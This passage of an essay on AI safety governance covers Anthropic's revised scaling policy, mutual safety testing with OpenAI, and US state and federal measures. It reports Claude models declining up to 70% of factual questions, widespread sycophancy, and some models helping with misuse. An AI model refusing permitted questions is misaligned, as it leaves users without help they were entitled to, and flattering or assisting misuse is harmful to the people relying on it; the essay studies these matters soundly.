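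Anthropic made a broader change on 24 February 2026, in version 3 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

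Anthropic's explanation is close to the race model. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This is much stronger evidence of competition's influence than a suspicious date, because the people who made the decision gave competition as a reason.

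Besides competition, Anthropic cites the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. In the policy, it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for pressure it expected, and it had built its existing safeguards at a reasonable cost without waiting for others.

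Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its classifiers and other protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For its most capable future models, though, some commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

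Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter's defence of the change, replies that the old policy always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Both can be right, since a clause allowing revision doesn't help much if most readers believed the promise was firm.

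*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but expresses concern that other companies will use the revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) already considered in their safety frameworks how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. Any of them might therefore lower its protections after a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

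### Testing a competitor's model

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. A simple model of AI development as a race wouldn't predict this cooperation.

Neither company's models did best on every test. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. All the models it tested except o3 showed some sycophancy, a few months after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude models followed their system prompts well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but would frustrate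 many users.

The exercise shows that competitors can share unflattering results when both agree to it. It also gave each company tests that it hadn't designed around its own model's weaknesses. But the two companies that volunteered already did a lot of safety testing. A developer that expected to do badly would have had little reason to join, so voluntary exchanges are least likely to cover the products that most need outside testing.

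### Changing the payoffs by law

If competition puts a developer at a disadvantage for being careful alone, a rule that applies to all developers could remove that disadvantage. Governments can also change a company's priorities quickly. US export controls, for example, led Anthropic to add a classifier to Claude Fable 5 within weeks.

State laws on the most advanced models mostly require transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises three of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same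 time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A fine that small would outweigh only a small competitive advantage. The laws probably work more through publicity, because courts, customers and employees can hold a company to the framework it has published.

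These laws target catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One teenager's death after months of conversation doesn't meet that test, and neither do thousands of sexualised images of different people. The developers' own frameworks have the same limit. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework ten days before the sycophantic update, though OpenAI's account doesn't connect the two.

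Regulation may have led OpenAI to cover part of that subject again. Its later Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet specific regulatory obligations, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company therefore has to assess a risk that its earlier framework left out, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT now flatters people less.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord includes SpaceX, which voluntary exchanges between safety-minded companies had not included. But the accord has no legal force,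 and its effect on ordinary chatbot behaviour will depend on what the standards require auditors to check.

Amodei wants legislation that goes further. His November 2026 outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. One speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. In the race model, a compulsory wait works like a higher μ, because a developer saves less time by skipping tests. Developers might then test more even if they remained just as hostile to one another.

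David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge has some substance, since a large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. However, the waiting period would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the law favoured Anthropic would depend mostly on details such as which developers it exempted.

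| Measure | What it does | Does it reach everyday chatbot behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Requires published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | No, catastrophic risk only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires published frameworks and faster incident reports | No, catastrophic risk only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Adds annual independent audits from 2028 | No, catastrophic risk only |
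| White House Accord | Commits six companies to safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |
| Amodei's proposals | Would add outside evaluators and speed limits | Hardly, since the main aim is catastrophic risk |
| Minnesota's image law | Bans tools for making nonconsensual sexualised images | Yes, for that one behaviour |
| Virginia's and Oregon's suits | Challenge safety claims and, in Oregon, the safeguards themselves | Yes, if the states win |

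The measures that affect chatbots' everyday behaviour are mostly state consumer laws, and a federal law could override some of them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that federal law should leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's leaked draft bill would displace so much state law that it isn't clearly better than passing nothing. For someone who asks a chatbot for advice, the wording of the exemption for child safety and consumer protection may matter more than the rules on catastrophic risk.
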